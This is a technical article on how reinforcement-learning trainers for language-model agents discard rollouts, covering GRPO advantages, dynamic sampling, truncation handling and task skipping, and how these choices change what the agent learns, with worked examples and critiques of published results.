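# Filtering uninformative rollouts in agent reinforcement learning: what is discarded and how it changes the agent

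## How agents learn from groups of rollouts, and where rollouts are removed

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at tasks. A grader scores each attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task over many turns, calling tools such as a web browser or a command line and reading what they return. Training one takes a very large number of attempts, and engineers discard a good part of them before the update. Some carry no information because every attempt at the same task got the same score. Others hit a length or time limit, came out malformed, or failed because a test machine crashed.

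A rollout, which many papers call a "trajectory", is one complete attempt at a task. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's rollout as a sequence that starts with the task and then alternates between the model's output (reasoning or a tool call) and the response it receives. When a model answers a maths question, the rollout contains only the task and one output. Agents' rollouts are much longer. In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) trained an agent on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, where a rollout often has 20 or 30 steps, with one call to the model at each, and takes minutes.

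Agents usually receive a reward only at the end of a rollout. *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a typical set-up, with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and nothing in between, and a maximum number of steps. A rollout that reaches the maximum has neither succeeded nor clearly failed, so researchers have to decide what reward to give it.

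### Group, baseline and advantage

A reward of 1 is hard to interpret alone, since the rollout may have been skilful or the task easy. Older methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) deal with this by training a second model to predict the reward. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, proposed a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. It samples several rollouts for the same task, a group, and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. Their maths model trained on 64 answers per question; Zhai and Wang sampled 8 rollouts per chore. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the baseline, which GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation:

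$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Ignoring the clipping that keeps each update small, the weights $\theta$ move in the direction $\sum_i A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$, where $\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ is the probability the model gives to what it wrote in rollout $i$. This makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all rewards in the group are equal, every advantage is zero.

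Every token the model wrote in a rollout receives the same advantage. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this is coarse for agents, because steps that helped are treated the same as steps that did not. The update excludes tokens the model did not write, such as those in a web page or an error message. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large model trained for agentic coding, describes this exclusion. This exclusion is the simplest example of a loss mask, which removes chosen tokens from the update. A loss mask can also remove a whole rollout.

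Many trainers now leave out the division by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) showed that the division gives extra weight to tasks the model almost always solves or almost always fails, and proposed a variant without it, Dr. GRPO. In a group of 8 with a single success, the division raises the success's advantage from 0.875 to 2.65. In an evenly split group, it raises the advantages from ±0.5 to ±1. The lopsided group still has a smaller total signal than the even one, though the division narrows the gap in relative terms. The absolute advantages sum to 1.75 in the lopsided group and 4 in the even one before the division, and to 5.3 and 8 after it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, therefore overstates the effect when it concludes that nearly decided groups end up with the strongest signal and evenly split ones with almost none.

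Let $p$ be the pass rate, the probability that the current model succeeds at the task in one rollout. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the average of $p$, while GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. An improvement at pass rate $p$ therefore counts $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times as much under GRPO as under Dr. GRPO. This factor is 2 at a pass rate of one half and grows without bound as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. A group with 7 successes out of 8 thus gets the largest boost available, even though a group with 8 out of 8 contributes nothing.

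The original GRPO objective also contains a KL penalty, which pulls the model towards a reference model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* drops the penalty because it is meant to keep the model close to where a learned reward model is accurate, whereas a rule that checks the final answer stays accurate when the model moves away. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops it because a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point. The penalty does not depend on the advantage, so if a trainer keeps it, a rollout with zero advantage still pulls the model towards the reference, and discarding the rollout removes that pull.

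The penalty is zero by default in a widely used training library, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation. With no penalty, a zero-advantage rollout adds nothing to the update, but it can still make the update smaller if the loss is averaged over all rollouts in the batch, as Zhai and Wang do. If half of the rollouts have zero advantage, the update is half the size it would be if computed on the other half alone.

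### Where a rollout can leave the process

A trainer can remove a rollout at four points. The earliest is before generation, when the trainer skips the task. Gholipour and colleagues describe GRESO, a method that uses each task's past rewards to guess which tasks will produce groups with identical scores, and report needing up to 3.35 times fewer rollouts for the same final quality. Skipping saves the most computation but uses the least information, because the guess is based on what an earlier version of the model did.

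A trainer can also cancel rollouts during generation. Zhai and Wang pause each group at step 10 of 30 and compare the actions its 8 rollouts have taken so far. If the sequences are nearly identical, they stop the group and leave it out of the update. On 100 tasks, this rule stopped 20 groups, 19 of which would have ended with equal rewards, and cut generation time by about 13%. In an earlier analysis of 100 groups, the rule would have wrongly stopped 4 that went on to contain both successes and failures. In all 4, the agents had begun with the same drawer-by-drawer search.

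The trainer can drop a whole group after scoring its rollouts. *DAPO* drops groups in which every rollout scored the same and samples more tasks until the batch is full, a procedure known as dynamic sampling. At this stage the trainer knows the rewards and doesn't have to predict them, but it has already used the computation needed to generate the rollouts. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), the trainer excludes an entire group if any rollout's reward is unknown, rather than counting that rollout as a pass or a failure.

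The last place rollouts can be removed is the loss, where a mask excludes individual rollouts while the rest of the group stays in the update. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* lists a setting for this, `mask_truncated_completions`, which excludes answers cut off by the token limit and is off by default. Unsloth's default loss divides by the number of active tokens. That count leaves out masked rollouts but includes unmasked rollouts with zero advantage, which therefore shrink the update.

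### Four treatments of a bad rollout

Suppose a group of 8 rollouts contains 2 that are correct, 3 that are wrong and 3 that hit the limit before finishing. A correct rollout gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The reward for the cut-off rollouts is a design choice, and it also changes the advantages of the other five. Each advantage here is the rollout's reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, as in *GLM-5*'s agent training.

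| Treatment of the cut-off rollouts | 2 correct | 3 wrong | 3 cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them as ordinary failures | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Drop them before computing the baseline | 0.6 | −0.4 | absent |
| Mask them after computing the baseline | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Give them an extra penalty (reward −1) | 1.125 | 0.125 | −0.875 |

Scoring truncated rollouts as failures puts the baseline at 2/8. The update then discourages reaching the length limit as much as giving a wrong answer. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1* reports that the final recipe for Skywork-OR1, a reasoning model, scored truncated rollouts this way after its developers had tried several masks.

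Dropping the invalid rollouts before computing the baseline leaves a group of five with a baseline of 2/5. The advantage of a correct answer falls to 0.6 and that of a wrong answer falls to −0.4, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), which trains planners for robots, computes advantages over valid attempts only. It compares each rollout with the mean of the others instead of the mean of all, which would change these advantages to 0.75 and −0.5. *GLM-5* also excludes rollouts that failed because the environment crashed.

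When the trainer applies the mask after computing the baseline, the cut-off rollouts still lower the mean to 2/8 but don't contribute to the update. *F-TIS* (2026), which studies training on rollouts from several different models, tests a mask of this kind. The trainer filters out rollouts that have negative advantage and are too far from what the current model would write, but only after counting them towards the group's advantages. In that experiment, the mask prevented a collapse.

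The extra penalty can make the update reinforce wrong answers. Three rewards of −1 lower the mean to −0.125, so a wrong answer with a reward of 0 is above average. This happens whenever the penalties in a group add up to more than the rewards for correct answers. With 2 correct answers and 3 cut off, any penalty larger than two thirds is enough. Dividing by the standard deviation does not help, because it rescales advantages without changing their sign. *DAPO* uses a gentler version, a length penalty that grows to −1 as an answer approaches the limit.

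It is tempting to regard dropping and masking as two ways of ignoring the cut-off rollouts. They are not equivalent, and a little algebra shows the difference. Let $q$ be the probability that a rollout finishes and $m$ the success rate among those that finish, and write $\nabla$ for the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. With large groups of fresh rollouts, and the loss averaged over the whole group, the expected updates are:

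- scored as failures: $m\nabla q + q\nabla m$
- dropped before the baseline: $q\nabla m$
- masked after the baseline: $(1-q)\,m\nabla q + q\nabla m$
- penalised by an amount $\lambda$: $(m+\lambda)\nabla q + q\nabla m$

The term with $\nabla m$, which all four treatments share, trains the model to be right when it finishes. The term with $\nabla q$ trains it to finish. Dropping removes the $\nabla q$ term. Masking keeps a fraction $1-q$ of it, three eighths in the example, even though no cut-off rollout enters the update. This is because the masked group's advantages in the table add up to +0.75 instead of zero, so the update makes finished rollouts more likely overall and everything else the model might have done less likely. A penalty of 1 multiplies the weight on $\nabla q$ by three and a half, from 0.4 to 1.4.

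Whether a model should learn to finish within a limit depends on the limit's purpose. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds. Some limits are part of the task, and the agent should know how much time remains. Others exist only to make training convenient, and when one interrupts a rollout, the learner should add an estimate of the reward still to come. GRPO has no value model to supply that estimate, so its users are left with the four treatments above.

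### Why trainers filter, and what it may cost

The most common reason for removing rollouts is wasted computation. Gholipour and colleagues collect measurements showing that generating rollouts takes about 70% to over 90% of each training step's time, though it took 49% to 58% in their own tests, which used shorter outputs. Zhai and Wang report that generation took about 95% of the time for their agent, and that in about 40% of their groups every rollout received the same reward. The share of such groups can rise as the model improves. In one training run in *ScienceIDE* (2026), where agents work on scientific codebases, it rose from 10.0% in the first five recorded steps to 47.5% in the last five.

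Another reason to remove rollouts is that their rewards can be noisy. Sound reasoning that hits the token limit gets the same score as nonsense, and *DAPO* argues that punishing it can confuse the model about whether the reasoning was valid. A crashed sandbox is a clearer case, because the model did not cause the failure. Removing rollouts can also make training more stable. *DAPO* notes that as groups with equal rewards take up more of the batch, fewer tasks contribute to each update and its variance grows.

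These are good reasons to discard rollouts, but the discarded ones come disproportionately from tasks the model always fails or always solves, from long attempts, and from fragile environments. Training on the rest introduces selection bias, a systematic difference between the rollouts the model produces and the ones it learns from. Evaluating a filter therefore means asking what the model learns, or fails to learn, without those rollouts, as well as how much computation the filter saves.

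Published results seldom directly address how filtering changes the agent. Gholipour and colleagues distinguish three kinds of support for a method: a guarantee that the update still serves the original objective, a correct update for an objective the filter has altered, and an observation that test scores did not fall. Most work on filtering offers only the last. Little of it concerns agents. Of the 29 methods in their survey that report learning more from the same rollouts, or as much from fewer, only six were tried on tasks where the model interacts with an environment.

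## Discarding groups in which every rollout gets the same reward

In a zero-variance group, all rollouts received the same reward. With a pass/fail grader, this happens when every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails. Dynamic sampling discards both kinds of group.

### How dynamic sampling fills a batch

*DAPO* introduced the procedure while training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. One training step runs as follows:

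1. Draw a set of tasks and sample $G$ rollouts for each. *DAPO* used 512 tasks and 16 answers per task.
2. Grade every rollout.
3. Count the correct answers in each group. Discard the group if the count is 0 or $G$, and otherwise add it to a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds too few groups for a batch, go back to the first step with newly drawn tasks.
5. Once the buffer is full, compute the advantages and update the model.

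Each update therefore uses a fixed number of groups, but the number the trainer has to generate varies. Discarding a group leaves its task on the task list, so the task can come up again later and produce a mixed group, one with at least one success and one failure.

### How often a group has zero variance

If the rollouts are independent and the grader is pass/fail, a task with pass rate $p$ produces a zero-variance group with probability

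$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

The first term is the chance that all $G$ rollouts succeed and the second is the chance that all fail.

| Pass rate | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% | about 0 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 41% | 17% | 2.8% | about 0 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Eight failures out of eight are weak evidence that a task is beyond the model, since a task it solves one time in ten gives that result 43% of the time. Larger groups are more likely to include a rare success, so dynamic sampling needs fewer extra rollouts. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on mathematics, dynamic sampling generated 3.4 times as many rollouts as plain GRPO with groups of 4 and 2.0 times as many with groups of 16.

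In real training runs, often fewer than half of the groups are useful. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on uniformly drawn tasks, with 8 rollouts per group. Between 46% and 53% of groups had mixed rewards on mathematics, and between 37% and 43% did on logic puzzles.

The problem appears to be worse in tool-calling. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on single-turn requests and another on multi-turn conversations. In each case, only about 20% of tasks produced groups whose rewards differed. They had already cut the single-turn data from 63,000 examples to 2,300, partly by removing tasks that were too easy or too hard for the model, so screening the tasks once before training evidently did not keep them informative.

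Liu and colleagues split each conversation into separate training examples, so the groups behind their multi-turn figure contain alternative next responses to the same conversation so far, not complete attempts at a long task. Zhai and Wang's household agent is a closer guide for complete attempts, and about 40% of its groups had zero reward variance.

### What refilling does to the expected update

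Let $g$ be the update that one group contributes, and let $a$ be the acceptance rate, the share of generated groups that are mixed. In the ideal case the advantage is the only thing that drives the update, so $g = 0$ for every zero-variance group. The average over all groups is then

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = a\,\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{mixed}], \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g]}{a}.$$

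The filtered batch estimates the quantity on the right, which points in the same direction as the unfiltered average and is $1/a$ times as long.

At an acceptance rate of 40%, an unfiltered batch of 100 groups has 40 that contribute to the update, and the trainer divides the sum of their contributions by 100. With the filter, the trainer generates about 250 groups to collect 100 mixed ones and still divides by 100, so the average update is 2.5 times larger. Okonkwo and colleagues recorded similar figures on a 7-billion-parameter model, where dynamic sampling kept 41% of groups and generated 2.41 times as many rollouts as plain GRPO.

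A trainer that kept all 250 groups and averaged over them would get the same gradient direction with the same amount of noise. Dynamic sampling therefore amounts to using a bigger batch whenever few groups are informative, and dropping the uninformative groups before the update. *DAPO* uses the AdamW optimizer, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so a constant 2.5-fold increase in the gradient largely cancels. The direction is still steadier, because with 2.5 times as many informative groups, the noise relative to the signal falls by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{2.5}$, or 1.6.

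The filter changes the contents of the batch but not the objective. Suppose half the tasks have a pass rate of 0.5 and half have a pass rate of 0.01. With groups of 8, about 93% of the groups that survive come from the easier half. The groups discarded from the harder half had no successes and would have added nothing to the update. The rare groups with a success are kept, and their weight relative to the other groups stays the same.

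### GRPO already weights tasks by pass rate

In the ideal case, dynamic sampling doesn't change the relative weights GRPO gives to tasks, though it can look like a curriculum that moves training towards tasks of medium difficulty. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) works out those weights for several training methods with pass/fail rewards. Plain REINFORCE, which uses the reward itself as the advantage, raises the average of $p$. Training only on the correct answers raises something close to the average of $\log p$. GRPO raises approximately the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which gives the weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ described earlier. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these transformations to $p$ itself.

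Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They found that GRPO weights each question by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest at one half and shrinks towards 0 and 1. Both results describe the same update. Li and colleagues attach their weight to the contrast between correct and incorrect answers, which is the average direction that makes correct answers more likely minus the average direction that makes incorrect ones more likely. If $C$ is that contrast, a short calculation gives $\nabla p = p(1-p)\,C$, and therefore

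$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla p = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;C.$$

When successes are rare, a given contrast between successful and failed rollouts barely changes the pass rate $p$. GRPO partly compensates by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dr. GRPO omits this division, so its weight on the contrast is $p(1-p)$, which shrinks faster than GRPO's weight as successes become rarer.

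Li and colleagues consider the weighting a defect because GRPO makes too little use of problems that the model solves only once in ten tries. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the weighting, the share of questions the model always answered correctly rose faster, and the share it always got wrong fell further. Dynamic sampling would not have produced this change, because it leaves the weighting in place.

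The formula with $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ assumes very large groups. When groups are small, those with zero variance keep the weight below what this formula gives for $p$ near 0 or 1. The table uses Davis and Recht's finite-group formula for groups of 8. Each weight measures how much an improvement in $p$ counts.

| Pass rate | Very large groups | Groups of 8, refilled with new tasks | Groups of 8, same task redrawn until mixed |
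|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.86 | 1.87 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 3.3 | 2.33 | 4.1 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 10.1 | 2.61 | 34 |

The middle column also applies to GRPO without a filter, because refilling with new tasks multiplies every entry by the same number. An improvement at a pass rate of 0.01 counts 1.4 times as much as one at 0.5, whereas the large-group formula predicts five times as much.

The last column describes a different procedure that is also called dynamic sampling. Ellison and colleagues use the name for a baseline in which the trainer discards a zero-variance group and samples the same task again, up to a cap. Every task then contributes a mixed group unless it reaches the cap first. This divides each task's weight by its chance of producing a mixed group, and with no cap, an improvement at a success rate of 0.01 counts 18 times as much as one at 0.5. Refilling the batch from new tasks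 does not change the tasks' relative weights, so a report that a team "used dynamic sampling" does not specify which objective the team trained on.

Okonkwo and colleagues state as a corollary that the choice of sampler determines the objective. If the trainer includes each task with a probability that depends on its pass rate, the expected update performs gradient ascent on a new function of the pass rates, determined by those probabilities. Uniform sampling gives the arcsine function, and discarding zero-variance groups after generation only rescales it. Sampling mostly tasks near a chosen pass rate makes the objective roughly the number of tasks above that rate.

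Okonkwo and colleagues tested the corollary on mathematics, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, and their results agree with it. When they set the target to easier tasks, the model solved fewer problems at least once in 16 tries. Harder targets raised that number until too few groups provided any training signal. The corollary assumes that rewards are pass/fail and that training on one task doesn't affect the others.

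### When a discarded group still carried a signal

The argument for neutrality depends on discarded groups contributing exactly nothing. In several common set-ups they contribute something.

The KL penalty, for example, still acts on rollouts with zero advantage. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sampled 512 answers per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and collected 190 problems from MATH on which all 512 were correct or all were wrong. During GRPO training on these problems, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update. The paper concludes that such problems mainly restrain the model and do little to improve it.

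It is hard to infer from that run how much the penalty's restraint matters in ordinary training. The model started at the reference and received no reward signal to move it away, so the penalty had little to correct. In a normal batch, the mixed groups move the model away from the reference, and the penalty on zero-variance groups helps pull it back.

Refilling also weakens the remaining KL penalty relative to the reward. In the example with 40% acceptance, the reward part of the average update grows by a factor of 2.5. The penalty part is an average over the rollouts in the batch, so it stays about the same size if the model has drifted equally far on both kinds of task. To keep the old balance, the trainer would have to raise the KL coefficient by the same factor. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its output varied, also becomes weaker relative to the reward. *DAPO*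 avoids the KL problem because it has no KL penalty.

The filter in *DAPO* can discard groups whose rewards differ, because it counts only correct answers while the reward also includes the length penalty mentioned earlier. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are correct and one is long enough to be penalized. After division by the standard deviation, the long answer would have an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others +0.26, however small the penalty. Under the published formulas, the trainer discards this group because all 16 answers are correct. The length penalty then affects training only on tasks the model sometimes gets wrong.

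Checking for zero variance in a group's rewards is less useful when rewards give partial credit, since two rollouts rarely get exactly the same score. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, trained models to repair failed tool calls, with rewards between 0 and 1 that combined an exact match on the calls with the similarity of the accompanying text to a reference. They sampled 4 rollouts per task and replaced the test for identical rewards with two thresholds. They kept a group only if the variance of its rewards exceeded the first threshold and the size of the advantage exceeded the second for at least one rollout, but not all four.

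A variance threshold discards groups that would have produced full-sized updates. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, rewards of 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71 give the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1. Discarding the first group is sensible if a 0.01 difference in a similarity score is noise, but it is still a decision about what the model should learn, and the rescaling argument does not apply to it.

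Taken literally, the rule on advantages rejects a group that splits evenly, whatever the threshold. If two rollouts score 1 and two score 0, all four advantages have size 1, so either all of them exceed the threshold or none does. Yet an even split gives the clearest comparison possible in a group of 4. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because exact ties are uncommon with graded rewards, and Su and colleagues compared complete training objectives without testing the filter alone.

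Some trainers go further and keep only the groups or rollouts with the largest differences in reward. If a trainer ranks groups of 8 by reward variance and keeps the top fraction, the lowest-ranked mixed groups under pass/fail rewards are those with one success or one failure. If the cut removes them, a task with a pass rate of 0.5 loses about 5% of its expected update, a task with a pass rate of 0.1 loses 60%, and one with a pass rate of 0.01 loses 95%. Although every group it keeps looks informative, such a filter nearly stops learning on the tasks where success is rarest.

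Liu and colleagues train only on the rollouts with the highest and lowest rewards in each group. They do this because the update in their tool-calling runs took three to five times as much computation as generating the rollouts, whereas in mathematics generation usually takes more. Keeping four rollouts from a group with 2 successes and 6 failures leaves 2 of each. If the trainer then computes the baseline from those four, it treats a task with an observed pass rate of one quarter as if the rate were one half. Gholipour and colleagues warn that choosing rollouts by their observed reward can bias the update. They think the trade-off is favourable when the discarded rollouts carried little signal and unfavourable when selection is aggressive.

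### Skipping tasks before generation

Skipping tasks before generation saves the compute that would have gone into discarded groups, but it is no longer guaranteed to be neutral. Some skipped tasks would have produced mixed groups, and the distribution of tasks used for training shifts away from the original one.

Liu and colleagues use a simple rule for this prediction. They skip a task if all of its rollouts were correct in each of the last one or two epochs (passes through the task list). To justify the rule, they measured how often an all-correct task was all-correct again in the next epoch. Over most of training, the probability was above 0.8 for single-turn requests and above 0.9 for multi-turn ones. Together with their selection of extreme rollouts, the rule let training reach a comparable score 1.7 times faster in the single-turn setting and 2.6 times faster in the multi-turn one.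 They did not measure the two contributions separately.

Even with persistence above 0.8, up to one task in five could produce a failure when it is run again. Some of those failures are due to chance. A task with a pass rate of 0.97 gives eight successes out of eight only 78% of the time, so one perfect group does not establish that there is nothing left to learn. Other failures may be regressions, where training on other tasks has damaged something the model could do before. Developers would most want to see these regressions, but they cannot detect them on tasks that are skipped.

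It therefore matters whether the trainer ever rechecks a task it has dropped. Liu and colleagues describe their tasks as "temporarily skipped", but in their formula each epoch's task list is a subset of the previous one, so a dropped task never returns. Implementing the text would therefore produce a different training run from implementing the formula. Gholipour and colleagues point out that permanently removing a task hides any later drop in the agent's performance on it. Several methods guard against this. GRESO and a similar method, HIVE, keep re-estimating which tasks are informative, while VIP gives a task fewer rollouts instead of none.

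Ellison and colleagues address a related weakness: a task's current pass rate is a poor guide to its future one. They first train a copy of the model briefly on 512 tasks and measure how the pass rate of every task in the pool changes. A task that rises from 0.05 to 0.20 is about to start giving mixed groups, while one that rises from 0.55 to 0.92 is about to stop, even though its pass rate rose more. They sample the first kind more often, but every task keeps at least a quarter of its probability under uniform sampling, so none is permanently excluded. The preparation uses about 15% as many rollouts as the main run, and it raised the share of mixed groups from 46% to 61% for the smaller model on mathematics.

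Predicted pass rates also become too low as the model improves. Okonkwo and colleagues examined two existing methods that estimate pass rates from past rollouts and choose tasks with estimates near one half. As training went on, the chosen tasks had true pass rates of 0.75 to 0.8, because the model had improved since it last attempted them. Similarly, the model may become able to solve a task it failed at the start, but a trainer that skips the task because of those early failures will not generate the rollout that would show this.

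## What experiments with dynamic sampling found

If discarding zero-variance groups only rescales the update, it should speed up training and leave the final model much the same. Several experiments report further effects, including agents that no longer collapsed during training. In most of these experiments, though, the discarded groups would otherwise have contributed to the update, or the filter also changed how much data each update used.

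### DAPO's ablation on competition mathematics

*DAPO* started from plain GRPO and added its techniques one at a time. It measured accuracy on AIME 2024, an American math competition with 30 problems, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. The baseline scored 30%. Masking truncated answers raised the score to 36%, loosening the limit on how far an update may raise a token's probability raised it to 38%, adding a length penalty raised it to 41%, and weighting all tokens equally in the loss raised it to 42%. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised the score from 42% to 50%, the largest single gain.

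Each technique was added on top of the previous ones, so the 8-point gain measures what dynamic sampling adds to a recipe that already includes the other four. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 8 points is fewer than three problems. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) left AIME 2024 out of its evaluation because the trend on it was very noisy for every algorithm tested.

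The gain most likely comes from the larger effective batch that refilling provides, since *DAPO* has no KL penalty. The ablation did not include an unfiltered run with a larger batch, which would have tested this. In a separate comparison on a baseline setting, the filtered run reached the same score in fewer updates. Total training time hardly changed even though the trainer generated more answers, because the slowest answers largely determine generation time. This result is less certain to hold for agents, whose extra rollouts also need sandboxes or browsers.

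### Keeping high-variance tasks in RAGEN

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) trained small agents on three simple games and a simulated web shop. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. In FrozenLake, it crosses a slippery grid without falling into holes. In the third game, it chooses between two slot machines named Dragon and Phoenix. The game agents had 0.5 billion parameters. Each iteration used 8 tasks with 16 rollouts per task, and each rollout was limited to 5 turns and 10 actions.

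Agents trained on the games often improved at first, but then their performance collapsed. Early in training, the slot-machine agent made varied guesses about what the two names implied. By step 150, it said in every rollout, in nearly the same words, that it would pick Dragon. *RAGEN* calls this failure the "Echo Trap". The spread of rewards tended to shrink before performance fell. In FrozenLake under PPO, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, and the mean reward collapsed at step 90.

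At each iteration, the trainer ranks the tasks by the standard deviation of their rewards, keeps a fixed share with the highest values and discards the rest without replacing them. Under PPO, keeping 75% of the data delayed the collapse on FrozenLake from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it for the whole run. The benefit was modest under GRPO. The final recipe keeps only 25%, or two tasks out of eight.

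A simpler explanation for the delay may be that the filtered runs made fewer updates per iteration. *RAGEN* makes one update for every 32 rollouts, so an unfiltered iteration of 128 rollouts gives four updates. If the filtered runs kept that update size, keeping 75% of the rollouts gives three updates and keeping 50% gives two. The unfiltered agent would then have collapsed after about 400 updates and the 75% agent after about 420. The 50% agent would have reached 400 updates only at iteration 200, the maximum length of a run. These results are consistent with collapse coming after about 400 updates regardless of what the filter removed.

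PPO also matters because its baseline comes from a second model, so equal rewards don't produce zero advantages. If that model predicts 0.3 for a task on which all 16 rollouts score 0, every rollout gets an advantage of about −0.3. Dropping the group removes this penalty, so the argument that filtering only rescales the update does not apply.

*RAGEN*'s main comparison cannot isolate the filter's effect, because the full recipe also removes the KL penalty and loosens the clipping. In the web shop, where rewards within a group varied widely throughout training, the full recipe did only slightly better than the plain one.

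### Template collapse and how RAGEN-2 measures it

A follow-up by Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, looks more closely at the repetitive reasoning. Trainers usually watch for it with entropy, which measures how much the model's output varies. An agent can, however, write varied text for each task while drawing on the same stock of phrases for all of them. *RAGEN-2* calls this template collapse. With $X$ for the input and $Z$ for the reasoning, the distinction follows from a standard identity:

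$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X)$$

$H(Z\mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning varies for a given input, and entropy monitoring tracks this term. The mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. In template collapse, $I(X;Z)$ falls towards zero while $H(Z\mid X)$ stays high.

*RAGEN-2* estimates input dependence by trying to match each piece of reasoning to its source. The trainer takes reasoning written for one task and computes its probability under every input in the batch. The match succeeds if the true input gives the highest probability:

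$$i = \arg\max_j \log p_\theta(Z_{i,k}\mid X_j)$$

Here $Z_{i,k}$ is the reasoning in rollout $k$ of task $i$. Retrieval accuracy is the share of successful matches. If the reasoning does not depend on the input, this accuracy falls to chance, which is one in eight for a batch of eight tasks. A continuous version takes the reasoning's average log-probability per token under the true input and subtracts the average under the whole mixture of inputs. This difference approaches zero in a collapse.

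In unfiltered training, this measure fell before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different filters and regularisation strengths, its best variant had a rank correlation of 0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy, so it is a better warning sign than entropy but still a weak one. It measures only whether the reasoning is recognisable, so an agent that copied the game board into its reasoning and then ignored it would score well.

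### Why low reward variance might cause the collapse

*RAGEN-2*'s explanation compares two parts of the update. One comes from reward differences within the group, and for a task $x$ its size is bounded by

$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x)\rVert \le C\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x)}.$$

The other part comes from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, which don't depend on the reward. When *RAGEN-2* sorted tasks into six bands by reward variance, the first part grew with the variance and the second stayed flat. *RAGEN-2* argues that regularisation therefore dominates on low-variance tasks and gradually reduces the differences between the agent's responses to different inputs.

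The measurements support the first half of this argument better than the second. The KL penalty pulls the agent towards its starting model, whose reasoning did depend on the input, and *RAGEN-2* proves that an agent held close to that model keeps a similar input dependence. The entropy bonus is more likely to cause the loss of input dependence, but when *RAGEN-2* varied the strength of both terms, entropy changed more than input dependence did, and success rarely improved. If regularisation were the main cause, weakening it should have helped more.

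The bound also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so it does not cover groups where that division scales up small reward differences.

### The filter and its results

*RAGEN-2* replaces the fixed share with one that varies by batch. The trainer ranks tasks by reward variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for at least 90% of the total. Suppose eight tasks have 8, 8, 4, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 16 successes out of 16. The first four account for 93% of the variance, so the trainer drops the other four. Three of those have zero variance, but the fourth is a hard task with one success, which dynamic sampling would have kept.

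The trainer does not generate replacements for what the filter removes, so the gains cannot come from a larger batch. *RAGEN-2* also shrinks the mini-batches along with the data to keep the optimisation steps comparable. The table gives the best success rate each 3-billion-parameter agent reached during training, without and with the filter.

| Training method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Maths questions | Number puzzles |
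|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
| DAPO | 16.2% → 21.3% | 66.8% → 68.9% | 90.8% → 93.6% | 95.7% → 97.3% |
| GRPO | 12.1% → 21.1% | 70.9% → 67.9% | 91.2% → 92.4% | 95.7% → 97.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1% → 11.7% | 23.2% → 23.8% | 91.2% → 92.6% | 96.5% → 97.9% |

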